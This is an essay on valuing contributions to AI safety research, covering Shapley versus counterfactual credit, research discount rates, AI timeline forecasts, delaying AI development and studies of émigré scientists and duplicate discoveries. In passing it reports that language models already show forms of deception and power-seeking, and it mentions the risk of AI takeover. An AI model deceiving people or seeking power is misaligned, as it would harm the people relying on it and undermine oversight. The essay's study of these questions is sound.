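Nuño Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argued that people should use a different measure, the Shapley value from game theory. A person's Shapley value is the average of what she adds over every order in which the participants could have joined. The participants' values always add up to the total they produce together, and people who contribute the same thing receive the same credit, so Newton and Leibniz each get half the credit for calculus.

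His main example has two donors, Alice and Bob, with $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project that produces 15 units of good, or each can fund a separate $1,000 project that produces 10. If they fund the joint project, each has a counterfactual contribution of 15, because the project would fail if either withdrew. If they fund separate projects, each contributes only 10. Donors who try to maximise their own counterfactual contribution may therefore choose the joint project, although the separate ones produce 20 in total.

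The Shapley value avoids this. In the joint project, Alice adds nothing if she comes first and 15 if she comes second, so her value is the average, 7.5. Bob's is the same. Each gets 10 from a separate project, so working separately is now the better choice.

But suppose Bob has already given his $1,000 to the joint project and can't get it back. Alice can complete it, which adds 15 units, or fund a separate project, which adds 10. If she credits herself with only half of the joint project, she chooses the separate one and the world loses 5 units. To decide well, she needs to know what will happen under each option, which she can't work out from her fair share of the credit.

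A defender of Shapley values can answer that Bob is no longer making a choice, so Alice should treat his money as part of the situation. She is then the only participant, and Sempere notes that the Shapley value equals the counterfactual when there is only one participant. This gives the right answer, but only by returning to the counterfactual. If Bob hasn't decided yet, Alice can also get the right answer from counterfactuals by including the option of agreeing with him to fund separate projects. The original example went wrong because each donor took the other's choice as given when both choices could still change.

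Shapley values also depend on who counts as a participant. In another of Sempere's examples, a charity's reminders lead to 500,000 more vaccinations in a government programme. If the government counts as one participant, the charity gets credit for 250,000 of them. If the government counts as ten separate bodies, each of them necessary, the charity gets credit for about 45,000 for the same work.

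Dividing credit is still useful for setting rewards, or for deciding how several funders should share a cost. For a job that produces 100 units and has three equally good applicants with nothing else to do, Sempere's method gives the organisation 75 and each applicant 8.33. The organisation's share is large because the work depends on it creating the job. An applicant deciding whether to accept needs to know what her acceptance would change. If the organisation would certainly hire one of the other two, her acceptance adds nothing, and she would do more good by taking any useful work that nobody else would do.

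## How the date of the work changes its value

The engineer with the job offer could accept it now, or train for three years first and be more able when she starts. If the deadline comes in two years, the training is wasted. If it comes in fourteen, she has eleven years to use what she learned, and by then people may know much more about which problems matter.

### Ord's five effects

In 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project, examined how timing changes the value of work on existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. He found one effect that favours late work and four that favour early work.

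Nearsightedness is the effect that favours late work. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may learn afterwards that a different part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

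The other four favour early work:

- **Course setting.** If a field is heading in the wrong direction, all the work done after someone corrects it benefits, so it pays to find out early.
- **Self-improvement.** A degree, a political contact or a better-run organisation is useful for longer if it comes sooner.
- **Growth.** Some work brings in more workers, who recruit others in turn. Ord thought that an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work, although growing too fast might change a movement's values or make it collapse.
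- **Serial depth.** Some research has stages that must follow one another, like the storeys of a skyscraper, and adding people at the end can't replace an early start. Ord was least sure of this effect. The business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

He concluded that people should spend the next decade mainly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave most research on specific risks for later. He allowed some exceptions, because early research can show whether a risk is credible, attract academics to the subject and give a movement something concrete to raise money for.

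This advice relied on having plenty of time. Ord cited a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median leading AI researcher gave the same chance by 2050. If AI arrives sooner, the case for delaying research is weaker, because today's models probably resemble the ones that will matter. The case for growing the field is also weaker. If one extra recruit led to others at the field's growth rate of 21% a year, that one person would become 2.6 people after five years and 100 after about 24 years.

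### A discount rate for research

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, commissioned models to compare programmes for students with programmes for working researchers. Students might not finish a doctorate for eight years, so the models represented the effects of timing with a single number, the research discount rate. This is the percentage by which a year of research is worth less if it is done one year later. At a rate d, a research year done t years from now is worth (1 − d)^t of one done today.

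At the default rate of 20%, a research year in eight years' time is worth 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17 of one today, so it takes about six of them to equal one now. For someone who thinks that research instead gains 20% in value with each year of waiting, 1/1.2⁸ ≈ 0.23 of a research year in eight years' time is worth a whole one today. The student's future work is worth about 26 times as much on the second view as on the first.

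The modellers justified their 20% rate by the way machine-learning subfields grow. Many start with a few people and grow exponentially, so early researchers work on neglected topics and influence everyone who follows. The modellers reasoned that if interpretability had begun one year earlier, it might have had 20% more researchers by 2023. They thought even 30% was plausible, and at that rate one year of research today is worth about seventeen years of research done eight years from now.

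The opposing view is that the most useful safety research needs more advanced models and better concepts, which only come later. The modellers accepted that better models would make some research more relevant. But they argued that existing language models already showed forms of deception and power-seeking, and that benchmarks and evaluations would stay useful even if the design of AI systems changed.

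If the deadline is known, neglect alone doesn't justify discounting later work, because a late year of work adds as much to the final stock as an early one. The 20% discount has to be justified by early researchers attracting others (Ord's growth effect) or by the chance that the deadline arrives before the later work is done. The discount therefore fits someone who starts a new subfield much better than the fiftieth person to join an established one.

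### Giving early deadlines extra weight

Cotton-Barratt answered Ord in 2015 by pointing out that nobody knows when the deadline is. If AI comes early, few people will have had time to work on the problem, so each researcher-year is a larger share of the total. Only people working now can help in that case, while many others could help if AI comes late. He argued that this is a reason to do more research soon, and to aim more of it at early scenarios than their probability alone would justify.

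He compared extra work on two problems: making AI safe if it arrives within twenty years ("soon"), and making it safe if it arrives in the fifty years after that ("later"). With logarithmic returns, the value of work on the first relative to the second is

(p_S / p_L) × (n_S / n_L) × (r_L / r_S).

Here p is the chance of facing each problem, n is how relevant today's work on it would be, and r is the total effort people will have put into it by its deadline. Cotton-Barratt collected guesses from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. The median guesses were that AI was 0.22 times as likely to come soon as later, that today's work would be 1.5 times as relevant if it came soon, and that the later problem would receive 10 times as much effort. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so extra work on the scenario where AI comes soon was about three times as valuable, even though that scenario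 was less likely.

Guesses of the later problem's advantage in total effort ranged from 1.4 to 30 times. Combining the lowest guess for each ratio gives 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153.

Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption about growth, that work on a problem always attracts more work. Raising the research stock by 1% today then leaves it 1% higher at the deadline, however far off that is. An early deadline therefore brings no special advantage, and the comparison depends on how much work each problem has already received. The median guess was that the later problem had received three times as much. The ratio falls to 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on the later problem about one and a half times as valuable. He expected the truth to lie between the two models. The first is probably closer for someone who mostly solves technical problems, and the second for someone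 who mostly trains students.

A more recent objection is that a later transition gives people more time to gather resources and understand the problem, and may also lead to a better future if humans stay in control. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, makes this case while accepting that early scenarios are more neglected and carry a higher risk of AI takeover. It estimates that a future in which humans stay in control is worth 30–50% more if AI research is fully automated by 2035 than if it is by 2027, mainly because a fast transition is more likely to concentrate power in a few hands. A researcher would therefore need to reduce the risk of takeover by 30–50% more in the early case to do as much good.

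Forethought thinks that experienced researchers who can start immediately may well manage this. Funders probably can't, because a field with little time left can't usefully spend tens of billions of dollars. So even on this account, the argument for favouring early deadlines applies mostly to people who can already do the work and is weaker for anyone who still needs training.

### When to spend the money

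Funders have a similar choice between acting now and building up resources. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Each year the funder spends some money on research and some on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest.

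Their best guesses included a starting fund of $4 billion, growing at 20% a year at first and eventually at 8.5%. Doubling a year's spending on research produced only 1.23 times as much new research, and existing research lost about 3% of its value each year as it went out of date. In symbols, the money M and the research stock R change as

dM/dt = rM − x_R − x_I and dR/dt = x_R^0.3 − 0.03R,

where r is the rate of growth and x_R and x_I are spending on research and influence. Influence fades much faster, losing half its value in under three years, and competition makes it more expensive to buy.

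In the model, research and influence together determine how prepared the world is when AGI arrives. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation does little at first, then a lot, then little again. The model also allows for a warning shortly before AGI, when the funder can spend some of its remaining money. Cook and Corlouer searched for the spending schedule that gave the highest chance of success, averaged over the possible arrival dates.

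In most scenarios, the funder should have spent 5% to 35% of its capital a year during the 2020s, while Cook and Corlouer estimate that actual spending was 3% at most. The recommended rate was highest when AGI was likely around 2030 and safety was hard. It was about 12% with a median AGI date of 2040 and medium difficulty, and only 5% or 6% if safety was hard but AGI was expected around 2050. In that last case, a funder with too little money to reach the steep part of the curve could do better by saving until it had enough.

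The recommendation to spend faster than 3% is more believable than any particular rate. The model has about forty inputs, and Cook says he thought about each of his guesses for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". He and Corlouer consider their treatment of research by outsiders the model's biggest weakness. The starting fund was also too large, because more than half of the wealth behind it belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed weeks after they published. In their model, a funder with less money spends at a lower rate.

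A different model, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, gives an optimal spending rate of no more than 5% a year, even when AGI is expected soon. Both models support spending more than 1% or 2% a year, but they differ on how much more.

The engineer can't use either model to decide whether to train, because time can't be saved the way money can. A funder who waits keeps the money and earns interest on it, but the engineer can't recover a year in which she neither works nor learns.

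### Start now or train first

Suppose she does as much each year as an average researcher if she starts now. If she trains for three years first, she does nothing useful during that time and twice as much a year as the average afterwards. Suppose also that there is a 25% chance the deadline is 2 years away, a 25% chance it is 5 years away and a 50% chance it is 14 years away.

Starting now gives her 2, 5 or 14 productive years, which averages 8.75. Training gives her 0, 4 or 22, which averages 12, so training looks clearly better.

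But with logarithmic returns, each productive year is worth less when the final research stock is larger. The table shows her contribution as a share of the final stock, in parts per ten thousand, using the earlier estimate of 3,250 researcher-years so far and growth of 21% a year.

| Deadline | Chance | Final stock | Share if she starts now | Share if she trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 25% | 4,760 | 4.2 | 0 |
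| 5 years | 25% | 8,440 | 5.9 | 4.7 |
| 14 years | 50% | 46,900 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| Average | | | 4.0 | 3.5 |

Starting now is better by this measure. Training comes out ahead in a simple count of years because of what she achieves under the 14-year deadline, but by then the field is so large that each of her years counts for only a tenth as much as it would with a deadline in two years. Cotton-Barratt described this effect.

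The probabilities matter a great deal:

| Chance of a deadline in 2, 5 and 14 years | Productive years: start now / train | Share of stock: start now / train |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 11.9 / 18.0 | 3.4 / 4.2 |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 8.75 / 12.0 | 4.0 / 3.5 |
| 60%, 25%, 15% | 4.55 / 4.3 | 4.4 / 1.9 |

If the two earlier deadlines are equally likely, training is better only when the 14-year deadline has a chance of more than about 61%.

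With the original probabilities, fairly small changes to the other assumptions also reverse the result. Training is worth more if it takes two years instead of three (4.3 against 4.0), or if it makes her 2.3 times as productive instead of twice. It is also worth more if the field stops growing after five years, because her later work is then a larger share of the final stock (6.0 against 5.6). If nearsightedness halves the value of her work in the next three years, the value of starting now falls to 2.9, well below that of training.

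The difference between 4.0 and 3.5 is therefore not enough to decide between a job and a doctorate. The safer conclusion is that counting productive years exaggerates the value of long training in a growing field. A job that also teaches her most of what she would learn in training could easily be better than either option.

### How far forecasts of the deadline diverge

Forecasts of advanced AI changed considerably during 2026, and they still disagree by decades. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, revised its estimates several times. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo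 and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

In November the change was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They mean, roughly, an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

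Their main reason was a report by METR, which measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The chance of such a large effect had been less than 4% in even the most aggressive forecast from the group's own model.

That is a lot to conclude from one company's rate of progress. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration. He is worried about short timelines, but in *Quickly, There’s No Time* he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Naam is more sceptical. He argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally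 show it handling much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is widening.

Ord's own forecast is far more spread out. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), he gave a median of 2038 for AI that was doubling the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. His 80% interval ran from 3 to 100 years. He also cited Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI, whose median for full automation of remote work was 2045.

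These milestones differ, and none is exactly the deadline for human safety research, but the different definitions can't explain most of the gap. For the engineer, the gap is roughly the difference between the first row of the second table, where training is better, and the last row, where starting now is more than twice as good.

Ord argues that people should plan for the whole range of dates when transformative AI might arrive instead of picking one year. They should hedge against early arrival, because the world is least prepared for it, while also supporting work that is slow to produce results, such as founding a field or training students. A book, for example, takes about five years to have an effect. He thinks there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives first, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. That is a discount of about 4% a year, much less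 than the Center for AI Safety's 20%.

He estimates that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for the deadline. People's best option is often several times better than their next best, so it can lose much of its value and still be the best. However, he wrote this before METR's report. If the November forecasts are right and the deadline is the automation of white-collar work, a five-year project started now keeps at most 35–65% of its value.

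The spread of forecasts matters less to the field than to any one person, because different people can prepare for different dates. An experienced engineer could be right to start now, and a talented undergraduate could be right to finish a degree first, even if their forecasts are the same.

### Postponing the deadline

A year's delay in the arrival of dangerous AI gives every safety researcher another year to work. Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez therefore argued in 2022 that 40–60% of alignment researchers should try to bring about such a delay, compared with perhaps 20% at the time. Their suggestions included evaluations that might persuade a company to delay a dangerous model, experiments that make the risks concrete and meetings that build trust between rival companies.

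Delaying the deadline, if someone can achieve it, reduces risk far more than adding a researcher does. With a five-year deadline, the field in the earlier example ends with about 1,600 researchers and a stock of 8,400 researcher-years, to which one average researcher adds 5. A year's delay raises the stock by 21% and reduces risk by about 320 times as much as her five years of research, so a delay of about 27 hours would match her contribution.

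In general, if N people of average ability are working at the deadline, postponing it by m years is worth more than n years of one person's research when

m × N > n.

This assumes the extra researcher is as productive as the average one. If crowding halves her contribution, a delay of about 14 hours would match it.

But even a 27-hour delay may be hard to achieve. If 30,000 people develop more capable AI and progress is proportional to their number, persuading one of them to stop for five years delays the deadline by about an hour and a half, and by less if the company hires a replacement. One person can probably achieve a worthwhile delay only by influencing a decision that affects thousands of people's work. Raising the chance of a six-month industry-wide pause by 0.6 percentage points would match the engineer's five years of research.

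Larsen and colleagues also argue that time just before dangerous AI models arrive is worth more than time now, because the field will be larger, researchers will be able to study models close to the dangerous ones, and AI assistants may speed up their work. They think a year of research with such assistants could plausibly be worth five to ten years of today's research. Extra time also helps research whose stages must be done in order, while adding people may not.

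A delay now could be harmful if it prevents a later one. Suppose the most careful company slows down for a year and loses the lead that would have let it pause for six months just before deploying a dangerous system. If each month of research at that point is worth more than two months now, the field is worse off.

To be useful, a delay must also slow less careful developers. Larsen and colleagues guessed in 2022 that the leading companies were more than six months ahead of less safety-conscious rivals. They acknowledged that slowing only the most cautious company could give the lead to someone worse, which Larsen considered the strongest argument against trying to buy time. The case for buying time is also weaker if companies already know how to make their systems safe but choose not to, since more research would not change that choice.

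Finally, delay also does harm outside the field. Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. He considers only how timing affects individual people's lives, and finds that under many assumptions it is best to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

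Working to delay AI is the better choice for the engineer only if she has a realistic chance of influencing a company's or government's decision, the delay applies to the main competitors, and safety researchers can use the extra time. A policy adviser whom ministers trust may meet these conditions. Most people who are good at interpretability probably don't, although an evaluation that leads several companies to hold back a dangerous model would be research that also causes delay.

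## What happened when scientists joined or left a field

Sometimes an outside event adds researchers to a field, or removes them, for reasons unrelated to how their research was going. Economists call this a natural experiment. It comes closer than anything else to showing what happens to a field when the number of researchers changes and everything else adjusts.

The two main studies of arrivals seem to contradict each other. American mathematicians published less after Soviet mathematicians in their specialities arrived following the Soviet Union's collapse, but American inventors patented more after chemists in their specialities arrived from Nazi Germany as refugees.

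### Soviet mathematicians in the United States

For most of the years between 1922 and 1992, the Soviet government restricted its scientists' contact with the West, and Soviet and Western mathematics developed separately. Between 1984 and 1989, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 for every American paper on statistics. When the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States.

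*The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) compared American mathematicians who had worked in the Soviets' favourite fields with those who hadn't, before and after 1992. Someone who chose a speciality in 1975 could not have known that Soviet rivals would arrive, so which Americans faced the competition was close to random.

The newcomers were few, but they published an average of 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with 7 for the Americans, and they soon accounted for about 12% of American papers in the ten most Soviet fields. They also brought ideas. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer before a Soviet visitor helped him.

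Even so, the Americans who worked on the same subjects published less. Borjas and Doran estimate that someone whose earlier work matched the Soviet mix of fields perfectly published 2.2 fewer papers over 17 years than someone whose work was unrelated to it. They describe this as a fall of about a third, but almost nobody matched the mix perfectly. The average American thesis supervisor had a correlation of 0.09 with it, which by the same estimate implies a loss of about 3%.

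The losses were much larger for some groups. The quarter of American mathematicians whose work overlapped most with Soviet research wrote nearly a fifth fewer papers in the top tenth by citations. Those who wrote papers with an émigré avoided this fall but didn't produce more top papers than before. Younger mathematicians suffered most. If their university hired an émigré, they were about ten percentage points more likely to move elsewhere, usually to a weaker department, and many with Soviet-style specialities stopped publishing.

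To find out whether American mathematics gained overall, Borjas and Doran used the Americans' publication records up to 1991 to forecast what they would have published afterwards.

| Papers per year, 1992–1999 | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Americans with most overlap (top quarter) | 5,062 | 4,015 |
| Middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 |
| Americans with least overlap (bottom quarter) | 901 | 1,253 |
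| Soviet émigrés | – | 371 |
| Total | 9,482 | 9,246 |

On these figures, the émigrés made up for only part of the Americans' shortfall. But the group with the least overlap, whom the Soviets should hardly have affected, published 39% more than forecast. Because the method can be wrong by that much, it gives only weak evidence about a difference of 2% or 3% in the total.

A second forecast, covering 1992 to 2008, gives a more favourable result. The émigrés published about 432 papers a year, and the total was 284 a year higher than it would have been without them, so their marginal contribution was about two-thirds of their own output. But the margin of error is wide, and the true figure could be anything from slightly below zero to about 1.4 times their output. The study is much stronger evidence about who lost than about how much the field gained.

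The losses seem to have happened mainly because the number of jobs barely changed. Mathematics departments that granted doctorates had 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later, a rise of 2%. Federal funding for university mathematics fell slightly in real terms during the decade. Harvard's president and the chair of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in, and all refused.

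Journal space was limited too. Borjas and Doran repeated the analysis for other countries and found larger losses where more émigrés had settled and where mathematicians relied more on international journals. These two factors explained about 80% of the variation among the ten countries with the most mathematicians, although ten countries is a small sample for testing two factors.

### Chemists who fled Nazi Germany

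In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish academics, and it extended the dismissals to Austrian universities in 1938. By 1944 roughly 133,000 German Jews had fled, including about 2,400 academics, according to the Joint Data Center's review *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*.

Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish émigrés and US invention*, studied how émigré chemists affected American patenting. They compared the émigrés' research fields with those of other German chemists. Patenting by US inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields.

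Chemists may have found it easier to reach America if their speciality was already growing there. To address this, the researchers also used the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933 to predict where émigrés would have an effect. This prediction depends on whom the Nazis dismissed, which had nothing to do with American demand. They again found a substantial increase.

The extra patents came from people who were new to these fields. Moser and colleagues found that the émigrés did not make existing inventors more productive. The other study also found that newcomers did not raise the output of people already in the field, so the two studies disagree less than their main results suggest. The cases differed in whether other people could follow the newcomers into the field.

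In chemistry, the number of patents and jobs could grow when émigrés arrived, because patent offices don't grant a fixed number of patents and chemists could work for companies as well as universities. In mathematics, an émigré who took a university post often left one fewer for a young American.

But Borjas and Doran's totals could have missed some of this kind of growth, because they count only émigrés and Americans who had published before 1990 and leave out anyone who entered mathematics later. The evidence on students gives little reason to think that this omission hides a large gain. Students of émigrés went on to publish 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than others, but they made up only 3% of students. Students of Americans with Soviet-style specialities published less, and the average across all students fell slightly.

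### What departing scientists took with them

Waldinger's *Peer effects in science* (2012) used the same dismissals to study the German universities that lost people, following physicists, chemists and mathematicians from 1925 to 1938. Those who stayed were no less productive after losing colleagues in their own department, even very good ones. Another version of the paper reports that doctoral students did suffer when their department lost good professors. Professors depended on the quality of their co-authors, wherever those co-authors worked.

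Whole departments did lose output when they lost scientists. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the effects of losing staff with those of losing buildings to wartime bombing. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and output stayed lower in the long run. Losing 10% of its buildings lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department later recovered.

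These findings are compatible, because a department loses whatever its departing scientists would have produced, even if everyone who stays works as well as before. It may also struggle to find replacements. The loss was much larger when the dismissed scientists were stars, because stars attract other good scientists. But science as a whole lost less than the departments did, since some of the dismissed scientists carried on working abroad.

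Co-authors lose more than departmental colleagues do. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still doing research. They compared these scientists' co-authors with similar people whose eminent co-author had lived. After a death, the co-authors' output, weighted by journal standing, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover.

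The decline took three or four years to become clear, about the length of a research grant. It was worse for co-authors working on similar topics, but no worse for former trainees or for people whose co-author had connections to the panels that award grants. The most likely explanation is that the co-authors lost a source of ideas rather than a patron.

Each star had an average of 47 co-authors in the data, so a fall of 5% to 8% in their output adds up to the full output of two to four of them. Judging by articles published by the time of the death, the star's own output was only about 1.6 times that of a typical co-author. A star's help to others may therefore be worth more than the star's own papers, although the two overlap because some of the lost papers would have been joint ones.

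This matters for an organisation choosing between one experienced researcher and several beginners. It is much less relevant to the engineer with the job offer, because the scientists in the study came from the top 5% of their profession and died at an average age of 57.

Eminent scientists can also keep other people out. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin compared the small subfields of 452 eminent scientists who had died with similar subfields whose leading scientist was still alive. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the subfield, but people who had never worked with the scientist published more. A 2015 working-paper version put the increase at about 8% on average. The newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

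Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure in the star's own field, not because the star blocked them by controlling grants or journals. Outsiders entered less, however, where the star's surviving collaborators had influence over funding or publication.

A study of co-authors alone would therefore overstate what a field loses when a leading scientist dies. The same may apply to AI safety if a famous researcher's approach discourages people from trying other approaches. However, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin warn against applying their results to fields organised differently from the life sciences.

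### Which case AI safety resembles

So far, AI safety looks more like chemistry when the émigrés joined it than like American mathematics in the 1990s. Its listed technical staff doubled in three years, while mathematics departments grew by 2% in four years. There is also more room to publish, because the main conferences accept far more safety papers than they used to and anyone can post a preprint or a forum article. If a newcomer opens up a promising line of work, others who take it up have somewhere to publish and a reasonable chance of a job.

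This could change quickly if funding stopped growing. American mathematics gained so little from the Soviet mathematicians even though they had plenty of new ideas. An AI safety field with a fixed budget could have the same problem, however good its recruits were.

Parts of the field may already be like this. An engineer who takes one of a fixed number of places on a popular interpretability team is in much the same position as an émigré who takes a post at an American university. Leading researchers also have limited time to read new work, and extra money doesn't give them more. Borjas and Doran suggest that this lack of time may be a more basic limit than jobs or journals.

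A good test would need an outside event that sent people into some safety specialities but not others, such as a visa rule that admitted researchers from a country strong in one speciality. If AI safety is like chemistry, the specialities that receive more people should attract still more, and total output should rise by more than what the newcomers produce. If it is like mathematics, the number of jobs should stay about the same while junior researchers leave.

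Anyone running this test should count people who join after the event, or they will miss the main effect Moser and colleagues found. The collapse of FTX in 2022 is a possible case, since it left some safety groups without money they had expected. But it changed funding and staffing at the same time, so the effect of losing people would be hard to isolate.

### How much sooner the discovery came

Even in a field with room for everyone, counting papers or patents gives researchers too much credit, because someone else might have made the same discovery a little later. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that the value of a discovery lies in having it earlier than the world otherwise would. If a mathematician proves a theorem that somebody else would have proved ten years later, she has given the world ten years' use of it.

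Bostrom concluded that much of mathematics and philosophy could wait, because superintelligent machines, if people eventually build them, could solve most of the remaining problems far faster than humans can. He thought it better to work on problems that need solving before such machines exist. A short delay in solving those problems matters very little unless it makes the answer arrive after the machines do, in which case it can matter enormously.

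The length of the delay depends on how often scientists duplicate each other's discoveries. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that they do so all the time, and that a discovery with only one discoverer is what needs explaining. Many apparently unique discoveries turn out to be rediscoveries of forgotten work. In other cases, a rival was close to the same result and stopped when someone else published.

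Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber examined 264 discoveries that more than one person had made; 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, and two had nine. About a fifth of the repeat discoveries came within a year of each other, and about a third were ten years or more apart. By Bostrom's argument, discoveries repeated within a year were nearly worthless to the world, while those repeated only after ten years or more were quite valuable.

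Merton still thought that individual scientists matter. Lord Kelvin, the nineteenth-century physicist, made at least 32 discoveries that other people also made, but it took about 30 other scientists to make them all. If each discovery came only one year earlier because of Kelvin, the world gained a combined 32 years of use from them. A very productive researcher can therefore add a great deal even if each of her results is replaceable.

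### The same method twice in three weeks

A well-known example from 2023 in AI safety involves sparse autoencoders. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes the model hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that represents the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as DNA sequences or legal language.

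In mid-September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues posted *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. About three weeks later, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which used the same basic method.

If only the three weeks count, the earlier paper's direct value was tiny. The chance that the deadline falls in a particular three-week gap is about 0.6% if it is equally likely to fall on any day in the next ten years.

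The earlier paper could do more by letting other people start sooner. If 50 researchers used the method and each started three weeks earlier, they gained up to about 2.9 researcher-years of work on it (50 × 3/52). The true gain is smaller, because they would otherwise have spent those three weeks on other useful work.

The two papers did differ, however. Cunningham and colleagues studied small open models, while Anthropic's team examined a one-layer model in far more detail. Together the papers gave better evidence that the method worked than either could alone. Without Anthropic's paper, the method would still have existed, but fewer people would probably have adopted it so quickly.

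The teams weren't fully independent either. Anthropic researchers discussed this general approach in *Toy Models of Superposition* in 2022. That December, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge published an interim report on using sparse autoencoders for this purpose, and Sharkey later co-authored Cunningham's paper. Losing one of the 2023 papers might have delayed the method by a few weeks, while losing the earlier work might have delayed both papers, perhaps by much longer. The people who chose the direction may therefore have made more difference than those who finished first.

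### Why discoveries made twice are misleading

This case is well known because two teams published at almost the same time, so it doesn't show that safety discoveries typically come only three weeks sooner than they otherwise would have. When nobody else would have found a method for a decade, there is no second paper to measure the gap with.

We should expect short gaps even when the true delay is long. Suppose that once a result is public, rivals who haven't heard of it keep working for up to six months and then stop, and that the next team would have had the same chance of finding it each month. The table compares a field where the next team would have taken one year on average with a field where it would have taken five.

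| Average wait for the next discoverer | Share of discoveries made twice | Average gap between the two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 39% | 2.8 months |
| 5 years | 10% | 2.9 months |

The observed gaps are almost the same in both fields, although discoveries in the second are really five times as far ahead. The share of discoveries made twice is much more informative, but it can't be calculated from a list of duplicated discoveries. To measure that share, someone would have to choose a set of results without knowing which had rivals, and then look for the rivals.

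An opposite bias makes discoveries look less replaceable than they are, because teams that abandon a project after someone else publishes usually leave no published record of their work.

Structural biology offers a partial way around this. Researchers who work out a protein's shape submit it to the Protein Data Bank, a shared database that normally keeps it confidential until they publish. Hill and Stein (2025) used these records in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* to find teams that had independently worked on the same protein before either result was public. The losing team had already done most of the work, so the winner's lead was short.

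Losing a race to publish hurt teams only modestly, and less than the biologists Hill and Stein surveyed had expected. Scooped teams were 2.5% less likely to publish and 18% less likely to appear in one of the top ten journals, and they received 20% fewer citations. The losing paper got about 45% of the two papers' combined citations.

These are effects on scientists' careers, and they don't measure what the field gained from having the result sooner. But they show that citations are a poor measure of counterfactual contributions, since the winning paper received more than half of the citations for a structure that another team had nearly finished. Even this database omits rivals who gave up before submitting anything.

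A similar study of AI safety could list important methods and ask the main research groups which ones they were already working on when someone else published them, and how soon they would have finished. The engineer can ask the same questions about her own project before accepting the job. If two other groups expect to finish it within months, she would probably add more by choosing a problem nobody has started.

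## How team size and field size change output per person

A newcomer adds her own work and also affects how much her colleagues get done. Suppose the engineer with the job offer builds a tool that saves each of 20 colleagues 5% of their time. That would add as much working time as one full-time researcher, even if she never publishes anything. With 40 colleagues, it would add as much as two. Larger teams also let people specialise, so that someone who is good at designing experiments doesn't have to maintain the servers.

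But her colleagues also have to train her, read her work and tell her what they are doing. The time this takes tends to grow with the size of the team.

### Adding people to a late project

Fred Brooks managed the development of an operating system at IBM and added programmers when it fell behind schedule. He later concluded that adding them had delayed it further. His 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month* stated the rule now known as Brooks's law, that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

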